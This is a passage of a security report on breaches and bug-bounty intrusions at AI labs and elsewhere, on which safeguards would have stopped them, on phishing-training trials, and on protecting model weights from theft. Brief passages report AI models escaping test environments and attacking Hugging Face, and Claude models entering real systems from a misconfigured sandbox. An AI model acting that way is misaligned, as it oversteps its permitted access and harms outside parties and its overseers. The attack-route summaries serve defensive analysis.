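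The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and searched them for credentials, much as an infostealer does. The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says they took "only limited credential material" from these repositories and no other code or information. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. An outside forensic firm helped with the investigation, but the published findings are OpenAI's own.

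OpenAI said the new settings would have blocked the malicious package, but six weeks after the Axios incident, these two computers did not have them yet. A company that introduces a safeguard gradually may reasonably start with its most sensitive systems, but an attacker can then use any computer still without the safeguard.

The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI used to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI said the attack had "impacted" these certificates but did not say whether the attackers had copied them. It replaced them all, reviewed past use of the Mac certificate and found nothing unexpected. It also arranged for Apple's approval system to reject new software signed with the old certificate, so that Macs would block a fake app by default. Criminals had used Nvidia's stolen certificates within days of the leak in 2022, and OpenAI's quick response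 would have made similar misuse harder on a Mac.

Replacing every stolen credential is difficult. The software company Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack attack, believed it had replaced all the credentials involved, but its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the company missed one. Cloudflare made the same mistake in 2023, when it missed four.

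### Hacktron's authorised test of OpenAI, July 2026

OpenAI pays outsiders who find and report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI took part, and on 25 July they reached OpenAI's internal code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes the route:

1. OpenAI's public discussion forum runs on Discourse, a program made by another company. It used an outdated component to process images, and a specially made profile picture let the researchers run their own code on the forum's server.
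2. On the server they found session tokens. OpenAI's single sign-on did not properly separate forum sessions from its other services, so the researchers could use a token to act as an OpenAI employee in ChatGPT.
3. The employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's account on GitHub, and the researchers used this connection to open internal code.

As proof, the researchers submitted a harmless proposed change to the code. They say they then stopped, without studying or downloading anything. OpenAI reportedly fixed the flaws within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. It also confirmed the findings, according to dpa-AFX (2026). Reports differ on whether the researchers took over one employee's account or several.

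The software flaw gave them access only to a public forum, which should have been of little value, but the single sign-on fault made the forum's tokens usable elsewhere. Like Drift's connections to Salesforce, the connection to GitHub then worked without any action by the employee, and nobody had to deceive the employee at any point.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to write the code that exploited the image flaw. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled to write it over several sessions, but an agent running on Opus 5 succeeded within hours. The researchers had a version of Claude with looser restrictions for security professionals, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help. They spent less than $3,000 on AI over two months, during which they tried the same flaw on several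 other companies. They said that, as far as they knew, only Shopify had noticed.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based cybersecurity to the US government, got into some of Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty program. Its staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

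Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, and that the data accessed included contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude.

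Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. It sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits from an alarming result. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something important and Anthropic could have done much better.

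Infobae points out that Anthropic's monitoring did not stop the agents from reading salaries and transcripts. The criticism is fair, but the 12 hours cover only the time the agents took to find a way in, so they don't show how long Anthropic took to respond once the agents were inside.

In early November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its own defences. OpenAI also promised to more than quadruple rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement. Hacktron was paid $6,500, far less than that maximum.

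### What one account could open at OpenAI

The harm an intruder can do with an employee's account depends on what that employee can see. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, as NDTV reported. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

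The same people said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools that researchers often modified, such as the closed environments where they test models. Some of them said that employees had been raising security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the employees described years of practice and OpenAI described its current arrangements. Hacktron's researchers reached the main repository in July 2026, which was a valuable target even without the weights.

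In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The move suggests that OpenAI, like its anonymous critics, saw a problem. Those critics may still give a one-sided picture, especially if former employees with complaints are more willing to talk.

Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company had at first disregarded them (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Two employees had also warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its models closely enough during tests, but executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked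 the AI company Hugging Face, which is a different problem from an outsider misusing an employee's account.

Former staff cite competition as the reason. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### Insiders at OpenAI and Google

An employee secretly working for an outside party does not need to steal an account to gather information. On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who was an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of planting an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room.

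According to a court filing that Reuters cites, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The evidence includes surveillance video, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reprints a still in which a man identified in the caption as Alfozan looks behind the television where the recorder had been. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

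If the allegations are true, his sign-ins were genuine and no identity check would have stopped him. The company could only have limited what he could find, or noticed that he was searching for things his job did not require. Limiting what employees can find matters more when a company has an internal AI tool, because the tool can quickly gather documents that an employee was technically allowed to open but would probably never have found. The recorder would have bypassed all account controls, since it captured what people said in the room.

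In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found a former Google employee guilty of taking thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI documents on China's behalf, NDTV reports. It is the clearest case here of an insider taking an AI developer's secrets.

### Credentials for AI coding tools

The Hacktron test showed that an employee's account with a coding assistant can lead an attacker to a company's code, and criminals have begun to look for such accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos investigated a Mac infected by a malicious program disguised as a legitimate application. The attackers had run a script to search the Mac's built-in password store for credentials to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Talos found no sign that they had used any, Help Net Security reports.

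The credentials would have belonged to a user of Claude Code, so the case is not evidence of a break-in at Anthropic. Depending on the account, a thief might only be able to use the assistant at the victim's expense, or might reach private code if the assistant was connected to it.

Talos also found that a worker hired under false credentials had used privileged access to install Claude Code and another coding assistant. The worker could copy code repositories and connect to databases, and the assistants could have automated both tasks. Investigators found no evidence of theft or other malicious activity.

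### How much depended on deception

The table groups the incidents by how the attacker first gained access. Credentials often played a part later, even when the attacker had not used them to get in.

| Incident | What opened the way | Part that credentials or access played |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Deceptive text message | Unclear |
| Mac with Claude Code, 2026 | Disguised program | Attackers searched for them |
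| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Contractor's worker | Worker already had some access |
| Google, before March 2024 | Employee | Presumably the employee's own access |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Employee | His own access to an internal AI tool |
| Axios at OpenAI, 2026 | Malicious package | Signing certificate exposed, probably not copied |
| TanStack at OpenAI, 2026 | Malicious packages | Malware took some from code repositories |
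| Hacktron's test of OpenAI, 2026 | Software flaw | Session token opened an employee's account |
| Cathedral's test of Anthropic, 2026 | Flaws in business software | Unclear |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Attackers gained access by deceiving someone in only two of the ten incidents, Mixpanel and the infected Mac, and neither is reported to have involved an AI developer's own staff. This does not show that employees of AI companies are hard to deceive. Two of the ten, by Hacktron and Cathedral, were bug bounty tests, and such programmes usually forbid participants to deceive staff. Their use of software flaws is therefore little evidence of which route a criminal would find easiest.

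The list also depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI had to tell users about the Mixpanel theft because the attacker took their data, and it had to ask Mac users to update their apps because of the malicious packages. A phone call that gave an attacker only internal documents might never become public, because the company would have no customers to notify.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

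No published account of these incidents describes a theft of model weights. Most of the assurances that weights were safe come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its weights, and OpenAI said that its main code repository does not contain model weights. For the 2023 forum breach, two anonymous people said the hacker had not got into the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and OpenAI said he had reached only company-wide Slack channels.

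None of the Hacktron, Cathedral and recorder cases is known to have involved an attempt to reach model weights. Hacktron says it stopped once it had proved its access to the code, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a recorder in a meeting room cannot copy a model. Infobae argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guard their models far better than their ordinary business systems, and that nobody got past the stronger defences in any of the three cases. The first claim is plausible, but these cases barely tested it.

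Undisclosed thefts are also possible. The public learned of the 2023 forum breach about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did, and only because people told a newspaper about it. A lab might not notice a theft itself, because copying model weights leaves the originals in place and an intruder using an employee's credentials can look like an employee at work.

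## Which safeguards would have stopped which attack

The attackers took such different routes that a safeguard that would have stopped one attack would often not have stopped another. For example, a hardware key does not help when a help desk agent enrols the attacker's phone, and strict help desk checks do not protect a password that an infostealer copied years ago. The table compares fourteen cases in which companies or investigators have described at least part of the route. It omits Nvidia, Microsoft and MGM Resorts because too little is public about how the attackers got in.

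| Case | Person deceived | What gave the attackers access | Supplier's part | What widened the access | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, January 2022 | Unknown | Control of a support engineer's computer | Sitel employed the engineer | Session already open | View of two customers' tenants |
| Cisco, May 2022 | Employee | Saved password and an approval | None | Attacker's own devices, then administrator rights | Authentication data, one folder of files |
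| Cloudflare, July 2022 | Three employees | Passwords, which did not suffice | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Twilio, summer 2022 | Employees | Passwords and probably codes | Twilio itself supplied Signal and Okta | Internal administrative tools | Data of 209 customers |
| Uber, September 2022 | Contractor | Bought password and an approval | Contractor's own device exposed the password | Other employees' accounts | Slack messages, invoice data |
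| Clorox, August 2023 (alleged) | Help desk agent | Password reset | Cognizant ran the help desk | Resets of second factors | Files, weeks of production |
| Okta's support system, autumn 2023 | Nobody known | Service account's password | Okta held its customers' files | Session tokens in the files | Files of 134 customers, five sessions |
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | Nobody known | Four credentials it had failed to replace | Attackers first got in through Okta | Service accounts | Probably 76 code repositories |
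| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Nobody during the thefts | Old passwords | Some came from contractors' laptops | Nothing more needed | Records of over 100 million AT&T customers, among others |
| Transport for London, 2024 | Probably help desk staff | Partial credentials and a reset | None reported | Higher privileges over three days | Contact details of about seven million people |
| Salesforce calls, 2025 | Employees | Approval of a false application | None | Bulk export | Customer records |
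| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Unknown | Connection tokens | Salesloft held the tokens | Credentials in the copied text | Salesforce data of perhaps 700 organisations |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Someone at Mixpanel | Unclear | Mixpanel held the data | Unclear | Users' names, email addresses and IDs |
| Single sign-on calls, 2026 | Employees, often executives | Password, second factor, session token | None | Attacker's own device | Email and files |

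Attackers deceived someone in nine of the fourteen cases, and suppliers or contractors played a part in nine. Suppliers are often involved in less famous breaches too. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

### What each safeguard would have changed

In the next table, "did" marks an effect a company or its investigators reported, and "would" marks an inference from how the attack worked. "Stop" means the attackers could not have got in by the route they used, and a dash means the safeguard would have made little or no difference. The inferences assume the company applied the safeguard everywhere and allowed no weaker alternative. "Recovery" includes the rules for adding a new second factor.

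| Case | Phishing-resistant sign-in | Strict recovery | Short-lived or bound tokens | Limits on suppliers | Narrow permissions | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, January 2022 | – | – | – | Would limit | Did limit | Unclear |
| Cisco | Would stop | Would limit | – | – | Would limit | Did limit |
| Cloudflare, July 2022 | Did stop | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
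| Twilio | Would stop | – | – | – | Would limit | Would limit |
| Uber | Would stop | – | – | Would limit | Would limit | Unclear |
| Clorox (alleged) | – | Would stop | – | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |
| Okta's support system | – | – | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Did limit, at Cloudflare |
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | – | – | Would stop | – | Would limit | Would limit |
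| Snowflake's customers | Would stop | – | – | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |
| Transport for London | – | Would stop | – | – | Would limit | Did limit |
| Salesforce calls | – | – | – | – | Would stop | Did limit |
| Salesloft Drift | – | – | Would limit | Did stop, at Okta | Would limit | Would limit |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Would limit | Unclear | Would limit |
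| Single sign-on calls | Would stop, except device codes | Would limit | Would limit | – | Would limit | Would limit |

**Phishing-resistant sign-in** stopped or would have stopped six of the fourteen attacks, more than any other safeguard. The evidence is strongest for Cloudflare, whose logs show that sign-ins with correct passwords failed. It is nearly as strong for Uber and Cisco, because both companies reported that the attacker completed the sign-in with an approval request, which a security key would have replaced. It is weaker for Twilio, which never confirmed what second factor its employees used. At Snowflake's customers, the stolen passwords would not have been enough to sign in if the accounts had required any second factor.

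In seven other cases, keys would have changed little, because the attackers used an open session, a reset, a stolen credential that needed no key, or an approval on the genuine site. A company also needs strong sign-in on its internal systems. Verizon found that attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13 percent of breaches, but CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security guidelines, notes in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39 percent.

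**Strict account recovery** would have stopped the calls from succeeding at Clorox if its allegations are true, and at Transport for London if the attackers did phone the help desk. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for security keys. The failed attempts at Transport for London suggest that staff can refuse a caller, but also that the caller can try again.

Rules on adding a second factor would have limited two more attacks, in which the intruders registered their own devices after signing in once. Help Net Security reports that Cisco Talos recommends having the help desk verify employees before they can enrol a new authentication method themselves. This gives attackers another reason to call the help desk, so it works only if the help desk's identity checks are strong.

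Short-lived credentials would probably have kept attackers out of Cloudflare in November 2023, because the attackers used the stolen credentials about four weeks after the first intrusion. Binding tokens to devices would have stopped attackers from taking over sessions at five of Okta's customers, though not from stealing the files. Binding does less against a relay page, because the service would bind the new token to the attacker's device. A company can close this gap by accepting sign-ins only from devices it has already registered.

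**Limits on suppliers' access** worked most clearly in August 2025, when attackers could not use a stolen Drift token against Okta because Okta had restricted its use to approved internet addresses. In most of the other cases, the customer could only have reduced the damage. OpenAI, for instance, could not have prevented the text-message attack on Mixpanel's employee, but it could have sent Mixpanel less information about its users.

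**Narrow permissions** would have stopped the Salesforce calls if ordinary employees had not been able to approve applications. In the other cases, they would mostly have reduced what the attackers could take. Okta's support tool, for example, limited what the attacker could do from an engineer's computer. But an employee who analyses all the customer records needs access to all of them, and a thief who takes over that account gets the same access.

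**Fast detection** stopped none of the attacks, because it helps only after an intruder has done something noticeable. It can still save most of the data, as it did for the company that cut off a Salesforce caller after he had copied about 10 percent of it. But attackers leave little time to react. The FBI and CISA say that Scattered Spider often looks for a victim's Snowflake access and immediately runs thousands of queries.

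Detection also depends on records that many companies don't have. Talos found insufficient logging in more than 40 percent of its investigations in the third quarter of 2026, partly because attackers had deleted logs and partly because customers had never kept them. It recommends copying logs from each device to central storage, so that an intruder cannot erase them, and keeping them for at least 90 days.

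The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider began with broad phishing campaigns and later moved to targeted calls. They do not say why, but a company that adopts keys without tightening account recovery makes its help desk the obvious next target. Doing both would have stopped eight of the fourteen attacks. These are selected, well-known cases, so the count does not predict what share of future attacks the two safeguards would stop.

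### What the training trials found

Many companies also train staff to recognise phishing. The most detailed trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed how 19,789 employees responded to simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023.

The medical centre divided the employees at random into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email saw a training page. The pages were either general or tailored to that email, and either static or interactive. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page. Each employee received one email a month, and the order was also random, so that no group had an easier set than another.

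Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than those in the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, says training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2 percent, which is the 1.7-percentage-point difference rounded up.

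The content of the email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. In the first month 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once.

A simple calculation shows why such a small improvement hardly hinders an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose he writes to 50 employees, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 percent. If training lowers each employee's chance by 1.7 points, to 8.3 percent, it is still 98.7 percent:

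1 − 0.90^50 ≈ 0.995 and 1 − 0.917^50 ≈ 0.987

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Compared with others in the interactive groups, those who had completed an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful people, but that explanation is less likely because Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among those who completed a static page.

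Ho and colleagues also looked at the employees' annual security course. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

The trial measured clicks, not stolen passwords, and covered one healthcare organisation. Trials elsewhere have reached similar or worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that those who saw a voluntary training page after a mistake were more likely to make further mistakes. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so it may have given some false confidence. The researchers were unsure whether their results would apply to companies with very specialised IT staff,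 such as software firms.

A later study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. According to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned employees about the consequences of failing another test helped at least as much. Most of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding employees that phishing exists.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared 12,049 employees at an American financial technology firm who had taken lectures, some with added exercises, with 462 who had not yet been trained. The trained employees clicked slightly more often, 10.5 percent against 9.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the control group was so small, chance alone could shift its click rate by almost three points either way. The trial therefore could not have reliably detected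 a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

Some results are more favourable to training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes an organisation where the share of employees who fell for simulated emails dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. A fall over time is weak evidence that training caused it, because easier emails can also lower the rate. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) adds that companies often train people because they clicked, so trained and untrained employees may differ from the start.

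All these trials used email, but the most damaging calls in the cases above went to help desks or employees' phones. Verizon reports that in simulations by phone or text message, the median success rate was 40 percent higher than by email, though this figure comes from only 35 campaigns. The trials also provide little evidence about training for help desk agents. An office worker has to judge whether a message is genuine, but an agent can follow a fixed procedure with every caller, however convincing. Drills may be better at teaching a procedure than at improving judgement.

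### Whether training speeds up reporting

Training might still be worthwhile if it led employees to report attacks sooner. Early reports let a security team reset passwords and warn everyone else, as Cloudflare's did within minutes. Lain and colleagues showed that reporting can work in a large company. After the company added a reporting button to its email program, about 10 percent of the reports of a simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive in the first five minutes.

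The reports were also manageable. About 68 percent correctly identified phishing, and an automatic filter handled most of the rest, which left the IT department with about one and a half emails a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who heard from the company that they had been right reported more often.

This is good evidence for a reporting button and quick feedback, but it does not show that training makes people report. Rozema and Davis tested whether it does and found that 9.7 percent of trained employees reported the simulated email, against 8.9 percent of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also examined 17 emails that had drawn both clicks and reports, and nine of these were reported before anyone clicked. Training made no clear difference to whether the report came first, although 17 emails are too few to be sure.

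The best figures in favour of training come from an earlier Verizon report, as cited by SpamTitan, a seller of email filtering. Employees with recent training reported 21 percent of simulated phishing emails, compared with a baseline of 5 percent. This is a correlation, and companies that train often may also have better reporting tools or encourage reporting in other ways. Ho and colleagues, who did not study reporting, concluded that companies with limited money would probably gain more from hardware-based MFA and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site than from training.

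Even a report within five minutes usually comes too late to prevent the first sign-in, but it can shorten the attacker's access and protect colleagues who have not yet opened the message.

### Why companies apply these safeguards only in part

Most of these safeguards existed before the attacks, but companies still have large gaps in their use. Talos found weak authentication or MFA in 33 percent of its investigations in the third quarter of 2026. Verizon found that only 23 percent of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured MFA on their cloud accounts. Organisations closed half of these MFA gaps within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and incorrect permissions.

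These figures cover MFA in general and do not directly measure adoption of phishing-resistant sign-in. A company could close every gap Verizon counted by using app codes, which a relay page defeats. Complete protection with FIDO2 keys or passkeys must therefore be rarer than complete protection with MFA of any kind.

Some old applications can check only a password, so a company that requires security keys has to replace them, put a newer sign-in service in front of them or exempt them. Automated jobs need a separate solution because a program cannot touch a key. The attacker who entered Okta's support system in 2023 used the password of an account meant for automated jobs.

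Contractors also cause practical trouble, because the company has to get a key to each of them, perhaps for a few weeks' work, and cancel it when they leave. A contractor with several clients may need to register with each. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended writing security requirements into suppliers' contracts, but Verizon's findings suggest that customers should also check whether suppliers meet them.

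Employees also lose keys, and a company that allows no weaker alternative locks them out until it can replace the key. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and each key has a 3 percent chance of going missing in a year. About 300 employees would be locked out if each had one key, but only about nine if each had two and the losses were independent. An employee who keeps both keys in one bag gains little from the second. The second key adds to the purchase cost but spares the help desk nearly 300 recovery requests a year, any of which an attacker could imitate.

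The Board found that workflow and usability problems still kept many organisations from adopting stronger authentication methods. A manager whose staff are locked out before a deadline has an immediate reason to allow text-message codes again, while refusing helps only if an attacker later targets the firm.

Exceptions for senior staff are especially risky because executives were the main targets of the 2026 Microsoft 365 campaign. An executive may demand an exception after a single lockout, and the IT department may find it hard to refuse. Protecting only executives and administrators is not enough either, because the callers in Talos's cases tried many kinds of employees.

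Exempting even a few employees from using security keys can leave a company at risk. If 95 percent of 10,000 employees must use keys, the other 500 can still sign in with a password and a code. At Cloudflare, three of at least 76 recipients (about 4 percent) typed their passwords into the fake page. If 4 percent of the 500 gave away both a password and a code, the attacker could sign in to about 20 accounts.

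## What the cases imply for AI labs and their model weights

The damage from a compromised account depends on what that account can access. Suppose Ana, the employee in the earlier examples, is a researcher at an AI lab, and an attacker has persuaded the help desk to enroll his phone as her second factor. The table lists what he might reach and what the lab could still do once it noticed.

| What he reaches | What he can do with it | What the lab can do afterwards |
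|---|---|---|
| Research documents and chat | Learn methods, results and plans | Close the account, but he keeps what he learned |
| Source code | Copy it and search it for passwords | Replace the passwords |
| Customer data | Use it for phishing or extortion | Warn the customers |
| Restricted models | Use them through her account | Block the account, which ends his use |
| AI agents that work for her | Give them instructions | Revoke their access and undo their changes |
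| Model weights | Run the model on his own computers | Nothing that affects his copy |

Few accounts should give access to all of these, but some give more access than the lab intended. Hacktron's researchers started from a forum session and reached OpenAI's internal code, and a worker at a contractor helped outsiders use Claude Mythos.

Research documents are probably the easiest of these to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how labs can protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass it on. An attacker who reads Ana's messages could therefore take something valuable within minutes, without copying a large file.

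AI agents are a newer problem. If Ana has connected a coding agent to the lab's repository, the attacker can give it instructions in her name, and it can search the code much faster than he could. The agent may hold its own token, as Drift did, which the lab has to revoke separately because it can keep working after the lab ends Ana's session. Giving an agent less access than its user has is also safer, because an agent can overstep its limits even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and got into real computer systems.

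### Why a lab cannot take back stolen weights

A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, because the company controls the system that checks it. Stolen weights keep working whatever the lab changes, even if it trains a new model, because the thief can run them on his own computers without any check by the lab.

A thief who has the weights is also free of the lab's controls. The lab can filter his requests, read the logs and block him if he uses a model through Ana's account, but with the weights he can run the model unobserved and train it further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

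*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, explains why a thief would want model weights. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only the weights, computers and the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

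Encryption protects model weights from a thief who copies the file without its key, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controls that computer may be able to read them. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor shield data in use, even from the machine's administrators. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

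### From Ana's account to a copy of the weights

At a well-protected lab, signing in as Ana would be only the beginning. The attacker would have to:

1. sign in from a computer that the lab accepts;
2. enter the separate system that holds the weights;
3. get permission to read or copy them;
4. send the copy out of the lab's network;
5. continue until the copy is complete, without anyone stopping him.

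AI labs can protect sign-ins with the safeguards tested in the earlier cases, mainly hardware keys, strict account recovery, and limiting access to registered devices.

The system that holds the weights should not accept Ana's single sign-on, because an attacker who persuades the help desk to reset it could then open that system too. The lab can require a separate account that the ordinary help desk cannot reset, and ask for the hardware key again before sensitive actions. RAND suggests asking for the key again before any action taken more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last check.

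This separation doesn't protect the weights if someone has left another copy in a less secure place. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. If Ana's laptop holds a copy, an attacker who controls it doesn't need to enter the protected system. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers and, for stronger protection, in a few centrally managed locations.

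Requiring a second person's approval makes copying the weights harder because the attacker has to deceive or impersonate two people. If he has a 5 percent chance of succeeding with each, and the chances are independent, he succeeds with both 0.25 percent of the time. His chance is higher if the same help desk can reset both accounts, because the two are then no longer independent. Approval by a tap on the phone is also weak, as the Uber case showed. The second person should use their own hardware key and see exactly what they are approving. RAND also recommends that two people approve changes to sensitive code, since an attacker who can change the program that handles the weights may not need to ask for a copy.

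Most researchers never need to read the weights directly. They need to send the model text, see its answers or train it further, and RAND recommends interfaces that allow this without exposing the weights. Such an interface has to be narrow, because if it returned even one weight per call, an attacker could call it repeatedly until they had them all.

### How long the copying takes

Model weights are large, so a lab can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Consider a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

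size = 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

time at 100 megabits a second = 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

A thief may not need to copy the weights in full. RAND warns that four bits of each weight could be enough for decent performance. Many models also consist of partly separate components, only some of which process each word, so RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The last column combines the two reductions.

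| Speed | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Four bits per weight | A quarter of the four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

These times matter only relative to how quickly the lab notices and reacts. Transport for London took about three days to cut off its attackers. In that time, a thief downloading at 100 megabits a second could have taken the full copy. At 1 megabit a second, the thief would have had less than 2 percent of the full copy, or about a quarter of the smallest version.

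The limit also has to apply to all accounts together. RAND suggests, as an example, letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. A thief with one account would need 500 months to take the four-bit version of the model above. With all 50 accounts, he would need ten months, or two and a half months to take a quarter of it. RAND therefore advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

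Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The limits do little to protect research ideas, which may fit in a single message.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels (SL) based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

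| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to a captured account |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA, usually by text message or app |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for access to weights, which stay on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, narrow interfaces, few people with access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, four independent layers of defence |
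| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers |

A lab at SL1 would be exposed to most of the deception described so far. RAND found a phishing service for sale at $400 a month that could get past MFA. The hardware keys at SL2 would stop a relay page, but SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Lapsus$ paid employees for access, so a lab needs SL3 to withstand a similar group.

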